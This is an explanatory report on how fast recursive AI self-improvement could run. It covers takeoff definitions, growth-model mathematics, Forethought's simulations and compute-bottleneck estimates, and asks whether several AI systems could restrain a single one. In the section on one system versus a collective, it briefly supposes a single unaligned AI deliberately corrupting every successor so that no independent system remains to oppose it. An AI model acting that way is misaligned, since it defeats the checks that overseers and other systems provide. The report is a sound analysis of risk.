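# How fast AI could improve itself, and whether many systems can outpace or restrain one

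## What is meant by self-improvement, a single system and a collective

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more in building the next ones. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for developing their successors, so a weak form of the process is under way. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how fast a strong form could run and whether it would leave one system ahead of everything else in the world.

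The classic statement of AI self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

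The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow rests on an unstated premise, that every better designer can afford the next improvement even though its predecessors have already made the easier ones. A machine that designs better than people do may still find that the next improvement is very small or prohibitively expensive. Good (1962) came close to stating this premise three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough for a baby Newton. He gives no argument for the small percentage, and he allows in a note that a brain above some size might meet "insuperable problems of organisation", as firms and countries can.

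The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this premise the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the first gain is also 10%, but each later gain is half the previous one. Intelligence then keeps rising but never reaches 22% above its starting level. Good's argument establishes only that each machine designs a better one, which is true in both sequences.

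The dispute is still about this point. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". The reply in *Rebooting the singularity* is partly to retreat to a weaker version of the hypothesis, which has better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for safety. Chalmers had also noticed that the argument doesn't need general intelligence. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a correlation between that capacity and the ones people care about. The correlation could fail even if the capacity does amplify itself, in which case AI would become very good at improving AI but not much better at medicine.

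The systems that now do part of the design work are large neural networks. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by adjusting them to fit data or to raise scores on tasks. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a piece of work. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code editor, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter a copy. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its developers and users legitimately intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals.

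### Three definitions of recursive self-improvement

Everyone who uses the term "self-improvement" means that what models can do feeds back into how models improve, but they disagree about how much feedback the term requires. A 2026 note from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts the uses into three groups. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The strictest use requires full autonomy, as in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which applies the term to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement.

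Whether self-improvement already exists depends on the definition. Under the loosest definition it does, since Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Under the strictest it does not, as Anthropic acknowledges. Under the middle definition, the answer depends on how much better AI raises the productivity of AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise that productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating unaided. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, with signs that it is rising.

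Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other, so the three do not form a single scale with autonomy at the top. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the terms in use since Good, includes a scale of milestones from the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra. The first, "adequacy", is reached when machines can just barely keep a sector producing with no people in it. An AI company at that point could dismiss all its researchers and still produce new models, but more slowly than before. Removing the people would raise output only at a later milestone, "supremacy". Conversely, a company whose staff still choose every research problem could keep speeding up for years. Clark has since described a similar "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies, alongside the "maximalist" one.

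From here on, this report uses the loosest definition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses the term in a "very inclusive" way, covering cases where people do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. The drawback, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, is that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in this sense. But the definition assumes nothing about how strong the loop is, which leaves that to be measured. The stronger conditions have separate names. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task that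 human researchers at an AI company do.

The "self" in "self-improvement" is also ambiguous. The post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems that do research build other, better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which a system rewrites its own design and keeps its memories and goals. Both count as self-improvement in this report. In the easy kind, the successor is not guaranteed to share its maker's goals, so the improvement occurs across a line of systems rather than within an individual system.

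### Four senses of takeoff speed

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2020 Matthew Barnett collected the competing meanings in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what those words suggested. "Takeoff speed" can refer to at least four things: the rate of progress, whether that rate is rising, how far progress goes before it stops, and whether it happens in one place or many.

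Two hypothetical developers show how the first three can diverge. Both start at the same level on an agreed scale of capability. The steady developer's capability doubles every six months for ten years. The accelerating developer's first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, and then its progress stops for good at eight times its starting level. By that point, 21 months in, the steady developer has reached about eleven times its starting level, and by the end of the ten years it reaches about a million times. Acceleration alone is therefore a poor guide to how far capability will eventually rise. Ord makes a similar point about mathematical models in which capability rises to infinity: probably nobody in the field expects that to happen, and such a curve may be the early part of an S-curve that flattens. The important question is how many orders of magnitude capability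 gains before it flattens.

The well-known definitions of takeoff speed each combine different quantities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured clock time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with minutes to days counting as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. His measure therefore depends on both the rate of improvement and the distance covered. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His test concerns how abruptly growth changes, since a four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling is growth of 100%. A "slow" takeoff in this sense can still end with the world economy doubling annually. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* reasonably objects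 that "slow" has come to mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

Whether AI progress happens in one place or many is a separate question from how fast it happens. The economist Robin Hanson thought that AI could bring extremely fast but widely spread growth, with the world economy doubling within months. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one project to outstrip the rest, which Hanson denied. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), also treat the distribution of power separately from acceleration and distance to physical limits. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), suggests that speed can cause concentration, with a faster takeoff more likely to leave one leader. Testing that link requires definitions of speed and concentration that don't already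 assume it.

### Where one system ends and a collective begins

In this report, a single system is one AI, or many copies of it, acting under one set of goals and one directing authority. A collective is several AI systems with different designs, owners or goals that cooperate, trade or compete. Good's 1962 essay proposed communication as the test for counting machines. It argued that machines would exchange information far faster than human committees can, and that with close enough links between them, whether to call them one machine or several would be only "a matter of definition". Communication speed is a poor test for the arguments in this report, because two rival companies' models can exchange messages as quickly as two copies of one model can, and either company can still cut the other off.

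A model that thinks about a problem for an hour instead of a minute uses more inference, but no other system joins it, so it is a single system by any test. This case matters mainly as a baseline for judging teams. Ten agents use roughly ten times the computing power of one, so a fair experiment on teams has to allow the single model the same amount of computing power.

A thousand copies of that model under one operator are a single system, because the operator can redirect or stop them all and because the copies share their weights, and with them their knowledge and blind spots. They are also a multi-agent team, the term for several agents that one operator assigns to one task. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sees this sameness as a reason to doubt the whole process, because today's agents are many instances of the same training and amplification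 needs diverse inputs. Most models of a software intelligence explosion nonetheless assume this case. One definition in Cunningham's survey replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives 900 times as much thinking per post. How much research that would produce depends on the gains from running copies in parallel.

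Models that belong to different companies and sell services to one another are a collective. Each owner can set a price, keep a secret or refuse to deal. The hope that some systems could restrain another concerns this case, as do arguments about trade, about whether the front-runner pulls away, and about spillovers (advances made by one developer that others obtain by copying, publication, purchase or leak). However, CeSIA notes that many current models share a basic architecture and similar training data, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. Two companies that rent the same model count as two by ownership, but if the model is misaligned, both may well have the same problem at the same time.

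In a whole economy of agents, nobody decides who takes part or assigns the tasks, and prices, laws and habits coordinate the work. Eric Drexler, a researcher who expects AI to develop as many specialised services, places self-improvement on a continuum, a view included in Barnett's list. At one end a single local system improves only itself, and at the other the entire world works to improve a system. Arguments about worldwide growth, and about restraint through institutions, belong near the worldwide end. According to the essay *AGIs as collectives*, an optimiser shapes the parts of a single system together, so they fit tightly and work efficiently. This is why a person with a brain twice the size would be much cleverer than two ordinary people working together. The parts of a collective are more loosely joined, but a collective can redesign how it works.

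The boundary between a single system and a collective can move. Good imagined that the first two machines, one American and one Russian, would meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves into one. A merger between companies could have the same effect, as could stealing a model's weights and then spreading the model under one owner.

### Three questions in order

The speed of the self-improvement loop matters because the same delay leaves a rival further behind in capability when progress is faster. Suppose a rival stays six months behind the leader. If capability doubles once a year, the rival trails by a factor of about 1.4; if it doubles every month, by a factor of 64. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. These figures depend on the delay staying at six months, and spillovers could shorten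 it.

Whether one system or a collective advances faster depends partly on how much developers gain from trade and shared ideas. If these speed up everyone who takes part, a developer that withdraws to work alone loses some speed and will usually have others close behind it. If they add little, or if the leader can use others' advances while keeping its own private, a single system could end up with no close rival.

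Other systems can restrain a single AI only if they are capable enough, still have time to act, and are themselves aligned. Speed also affects whether they are aligned. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. If all later systems descend from that one, no independent system remains to oppose it.

In the 1962 essay, Good instead thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Good's famous sentence about the last invention ends with a condition that many quotations omit, though Gizmodo included it, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. If the only machine were not docile, there would be no other machine able to restrain it. With several machines, others might be able to restrain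 it, but there would also be a risk of the conflict Good wanted to avoid.

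## When better software speeds up its own improvement

Whether AI progress can keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware depends on two opposing effects. Each software improvement lets the same chips do more research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. "Software" in this debate means everything that improves AI other than more hardware: learning algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the tools developers build around a model.

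Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the balance with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The papers make the researchers more efficient, so the same hardware can run more of them. Suppose one researcher doubles efficiency by writing two papers, which takes two months. If the next doubling needs six papers, two researchers finish it in three months, and if the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows down. Suppose instead that the number of papers per doubling rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 and about 1.1, and if the pattern continued forever, the infinite series would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the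 workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed grows less than twofold from one doubling to the next.

### From Jones's law to a threshold

The usual mathematical version of this argument comes from the economics of growth. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described how research adds to a stock of ideas:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The parallel-labour exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The idea-difficulty exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ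 · A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and technology doubles, the growth rate with the same researchers falls to about 71% of what it was.

With a constant number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. In Jones's account, growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise at the same rate as A^β. This happens when technology doubles λ/β times for every doubling of the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research.

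AI changes the model by making the workforce depend on the technology. Let A now stand for software efficiency, meaning how much research labour a unit of computing power yields, and let C be the amount of hardware. The supply of AI labour is then L = C · A. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same move decades ago, in models where AI labour speeds up the improvement of hardware. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

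growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the growth rate changes only with A. As A increases, the growth rate rises if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and falls if r is less than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Here r always means λ/β. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. Both quantities pass 1 where λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere, so a value of r from one paper can't be used in another without checking the definition.

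Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months. With λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 (1.1 on Ord's definition), and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take about 22 months, and the eleventh takes 1.5 months. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. Ten doublings then take about 42 months, and the eleventh takes 6 months. The two cases diverge slowly, though. After one year, software has doubled 4.5 times in the accelerating case and 3.6 times in the decelerating one, and an observer with only rough measures of software progress might well be unable to tell which case it was.

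The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Halving both exponents, to 0.3 and 0.25, leaves r at 1.2, but ten doublings take about 26 months instead of 22.

If the case with λ = 0.6 continued indefinitely, software would double infinitely many times within 45 months, so the curve must flatten before then. Ord also cautions that A measures only efficiency. Hardware that runs more and more researchers of unchanged ability produces what Ord calls a "labour explosion", but nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. The labour version is something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to make itself smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more useful.

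### Estimating the returns from past progress

Jones's law also applies to human researchers, so we can estimate r before AI has taken over the work. The quickest way is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and the number of researchers by 20%, r is about 1.5. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods and found that it can be badly misleading.

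Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. But a statistical model fitted to about 255 data points gives 0.83, which is below the threshold.

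For four other fields, they had only an average doubling time for efficiency, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. With so little data, they started from a very wide range of possible values for r and used the single observation to narrow it.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Growth-rate shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
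| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The chess interval is an approximation from the standard error of 0.15. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1, and the evidence for that estimate is weak. Erdil and colleagues based it on the two-year doubling of Moore's law and an earlier paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware had. They also stress that they couldn't test whether Jones's law fits each field at all, because they had only one observation per field.

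The measure of research effort is a bigger problem. A count of authors leaves out the growing computing power available for their experiments, so an estimate based on it may attribute to people progress that hardware partly caused. Erdil and colleagues cite this as an example of how an estimate can go wrong. They also fitted the law to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and found no statistically significant evidence that more research had raised productivity. Research and productivity had risen together so closely that the 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

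Eth and Davidson start from the estimate for computer vision because it concerns deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. The chess program as analysed, the SAT solvers and linear programming mostly don't use it. Eth and Davidson argue that the vision estimate is too low because it leaves out gains from work done after a model's main training run, which might double it, and new capabilities, which might double it again. A cruder method divides the median yearly gain across many kinds of algorithm (28%) by the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7%), which gives an r of about 4. Their best guess for recent years is therefore an r of roughly 1 to 4.

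But researchers made that progress while hardware was growing. They could run more experiments each year and find easy ideas at scales of computing that nobody had tried. Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They estimate a 30% to 60% probability of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stays constant after full automation and people do not intervene to slow progress.

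The vision data also measure a slightly different kind of efficiency from the one in the model. They record how much computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power each one needs to run. Eth and Davidson respond that the two kinds of efficiency have improved at similar rates. In OpenAI's figures for image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

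There is less direct support for the assumption that each doubling of cumulative research produces the same number of software doublings. Eth and Davidson point to industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, where each doubling of cumulative production has tended to cut costs by a constant percentage. But this evidence is mostly about experience in making things, not research, and Eth and Davidson admit that a mistake in this assumption could turn their analysis "on its head".

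Progress could be fast even with an r below 1. If software were doubling every month when full automation arrived, and r were 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Their calculation ignores losses from parallel work. They roughly estimate that this improvement is comparable to the yearly growth in AI capacity when they wrote, including hardware growth. The slowdown would also start from systems that could already do all the research themselves.

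### Simulating the period after full automation

How much progress would follow also depends on how fast software is improving at the start and how much room for improvement is left. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, combines these quantities with r in a simulation. The simulation starts at full automation, in the version already mentioned (30 AI systems per researcher, each at 30 times human speed), and keeps hardware fixed.

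The simulation repeats four lines of code. Software doubles, and the clock moves forward by the current doubling time. The threshold formula then gives the next doubling time. Finally, r drops by a fixed step, chosen so that r reaches zero when software cannot improve any further.

*Initial speed-up.* In a simple version of the model, the 900-fold increase in thinking makes research about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace by a factor of about 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 5.5. The gain is far below 900 because some work is duplicated and researchers have to wait for experiments. A survey of five AI researchers gave a similar range. Their estimates of the total effect implied that software would progress about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates for each source of gain implied 28 times. Forethought uses a range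 of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It chose a cautious range partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

*Returns to software research.* Here Forethought starts from the vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it in steps:

- It doubles the figure to 2.8, because more efficient training can produce a cleverer model, and a cleverer model is worth more than extra copies of the old one.
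- It raises that to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
- It lowers it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore.
- It takes off another 0.5 for the ideas that researchers will have used up by about 2030.

That leaves a median of 1.2, and Forethought puts the range at 0.4 to 3.6. On the logarithmic scale that the simulation uses, about 58% of this range lies above 1, which is why Forethought estimates a 60% chance of acceleration.

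The result depends heavily on the first adjustment, which doubles the estimate to account for cleverer models. Each adjustment multiplies the estimate (the last takes off about 30%), so without the doubling the median would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. The evidence for a factor of two is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. In an appendix, Forethought estimates r from running efficiency alone and still gets 1 to 2, but that estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware and used-up ideas, which would lower it to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. On Forethought's own figures, acceleration is likely only if cleverer AI researchers are worth considerably more than additional ones. This is plausible, since some discoveries may be beyond any number of average researchers, but nobody has data on researchers far above the human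 range.

*Distance to the limits.* Forethought guesses that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient after full automation. The first 2 to 6 would make AI training as efficient as human learning. A brain performs roughly 10^24 operations to reach adult expertise, while training an AI to that level might take 10^28. The other 4 to 10 would make training more efficient than the brain. Some of these further gains have supporting arguments. For instance, a brain sees far too little data for its size by the rules of thumb for training language models, and a better balance might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Others are close to pure guesses, such as a factor of 3 to 30 from fundamentally better learning algorithms.

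Effective compute, which is hardware multiplied by software efficiency, had been growing about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats the range as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The size of the range matters because r shrinks as software improves. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way through the range, and progress slows from then on. This is also why Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, while many improvements remain.

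A fourth parameter, which Forethought treats as less important, controls how sharply the pace changes. It is the parallel-labour exponent, discounted for the role of experiments in research, and it ranges from 0.15 to 0.6.

### What the simulation found

Forethought ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with each parameter drawn at random from its range. It compared the resulting software progress with recent AI progress from all sources, half of which it attributes to hardware. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore means six years of software progress in that year, measured at recent rates.

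| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year results to about 60% and 20%. It concludes that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. In a variant where the speed-up builds gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, presumably because that variant uses a higher r and more distant limits.

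The one-year results depend little on feedback. If software kept its initial speed-up for a year, without accelerating, slowing down or meeting a limit, it would have to improve at 6 times its old pace to deliver three years of progress, and at 20 times to deliver ten. Under Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, the chances of this are 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the simulation. Feedback makes a clear difference over four months, when a constant speed-up would produce three years of progress in only about 21% of cases and ten years in none. Someone who doubts that r exceeds 1 could therefore still accept something close to the one-year figures. Doubt about the initial speed-up is a reason to reject all four estimates.

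The growth equations, Monte Carlo simulation and probability of 57% can make the forecast look better founded than it is, and a casual reader may reasonably assume that a lot of data lies behind them. Two of the estimates of the initial speed-up come from asking the same five people, and no known physical limit obviously caps the gain from better learning algorithms at a factor of 30 rather than 3,000.

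Forethought concedes much of this. It calls the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", says that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", and singles out the distance to the limits as especially uncertain. In its defence, it says that the model is very simple and that most of the paper's length goes into estimating each input from several angles. It adds that writing the inputs down shows what they imply and lets anyone who disagrees enter their own, for which it provides an online tool. This answers the charge of needless complexity well, but evidence about the limits is still missing. The limits affect the chance of ten years' progress much more than the chance of three, so the 20% figure deserves less trust than the 60% figure.

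Holding hardware fixed makes the question easier to analyse, but in practice AI could also help to design and pay for better chips. Past returns to research have been higher for hardware than for software, and Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r between 5 and 7 for hardware. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the model to an economy where AI does some of the work in every sector and the proceeds buy more computing power. They calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to it as automating one in the production of final goods. Close to the 13% threshold, the explosion could still take many decades. In one illustrative calculation, with software research fully automated and a small share of tasks automated elsewhere,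 it takes less than six years. Both results assume that the tasks left to people never hold back the rest, but Davidson and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to be important.

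## How computing power and unautomated tasks limit the loop

A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole process because other inputs cannot replace it. Computing power and human labour could both be bottlenecks in the self-improvement loop. AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas, and they need people for any research tasks they cannot do themselves. How much a shortage matters depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Two brands of petrol are substitutes, because a driver who runs out of one can use the other. Buses and drivers are complements, so a company with ten buses gains little from an eleventh driver.

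Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Most of the debate puts it into a constant-elasticity production function:

effort = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Effort replaces the number of researchers in Jones's law. K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. When σ is very large, either can replace the other. The dividing line is σ = 1, where the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb–Douglas function. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the computing term, which limits effort however much labour is added.

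Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculated this ceiling for several values of σ, assuming equal weights on the two inputs and a pace of progress proportional to effort. The last two columns of the table come from the same formula, with research labour increased a thousandfold and computing power held fixed.

| σ | Ceiling on the speed-up | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | r needed to keep accelerating at that point |
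|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 | 3 |
| 1 | none | 32 | 2 |

Sustaining acceleration is harder than sustaining fast progress. If 1% more labour adds s% to effort, progress on fixed hardware accelerates only when s · r is above 1. With equal weights, s starts at 0.5, so r has to exceed 2. If σ is above 1, s rises towards 1 as labour grows, and the condition becomes the usual r > 1. If σ is below 1, s falls towards zero and the acceleration eventually ends. At a σ of 0.83, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour lowers s to 0.2. Acceleration would then require an r above 5, even though the pace would be only a third of the way to its ceiling.

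Sceptics have taken their value for σ from manufacturing, where one study of American factories put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. Writers at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued that at this value a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought objects that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies varies only about twofold, and that the extra labour in them comes from more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. These are good reasons not to rely on 0.7, but they don't establish a better estimate.

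### What the spending of four AI companies shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that keeps its costs down will respond by using more computation per researcher, about σ% more for each 1% fall in the relative price of computation. If σ is above 1, the company buys so much more that computing takes a growing share of its research budget even though each unit costs less.

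The share did grow, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). In this version, labour easily substitutes for computing power.

But units of computation may be the wrong thing to count, because experiments may have to grow with the models to reveal anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of full-size experiments a company could run, which is its research computing divided by its training computing. This reverses the price trend, because training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, and the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The new estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable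 from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu point to one sign that the simpler version is wrong. If it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change the estimate, but the estimate moves from 2.58 to −0.10. The full-size version has weaker data, however. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption means that the number of full-size experiments, one of the two inputs this version compares, never changes in the data. The ratio itself is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, though an error in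 the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year.

The simpler version isn't robust either. Its σ fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. Neither estimate is strong evidence, and Chan, Winter and colleagues reasonably call the evidence on computing "mixed" in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

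Even the intermediate case, σ = 1, makes an explosion less likely. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume that companies spend efficiently, so that the weight on computing equals its share of research spending, about two-thirds. Labour then has a weight of one-third, which reduces their central estimates of r for three fields of AI from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The Forethought simulation also more than halved r to allow for fixed hardware, but it first nearly tripled r to allow for smarter models and improvements made after training. The two analyses disagree mainly about that increase, and much less about how far a shortage of computing power slows research.

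A direct test would deliberately vary the inputs. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much software progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well. They also suggest two cheaper substitutes, which are using AI agents as the labour and asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two versions also requires tests at several model sizes, because the versions differ over whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, though very few organisations can afford a training run at the largest sizes.

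### Three ways round a shortage of computing power

People who doubt that computing power is a bottleneck usually argue that AI researchers would get much more out of the same chips. They could run smaller experiments, choose their experiments better, and write code that uses less computing power for each one.

If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably showed which ideas work, a fixed stock of chips could run a thousand times as many tests. This is already partly possible because researchers can predict a large model's error from a series of small ones. But many past improvements would have looked unimpressive in small tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of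 which only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. Researchers may have found so many scale-dependent improvements because they expected ever larger computers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and they might find other kinds if hardware stopped growing.

A fixed reduction in test size also wouldn't remove the ceiling. In Whitfill and Wu's full-size version, learning from tests a thousand times smaller only raises it a thousandfold. To remove it, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests.

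Forethought argues against the ceiling on historical grounds. Algorithms have kept improving even though training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which reduces the number of full-size experiments the world could run. Cunningham and colleagues collect growth rates that support the claim of a reduction. Computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and training runs four- to fivefold, so the number of possible full-size runs falls by roughly a fifth to a third each year. Continued progress despite this decline is strong evidence against a σ of zero, at which progress should have slowed in proportion. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because a fast-growing research workforce could have made up for much of the loss.

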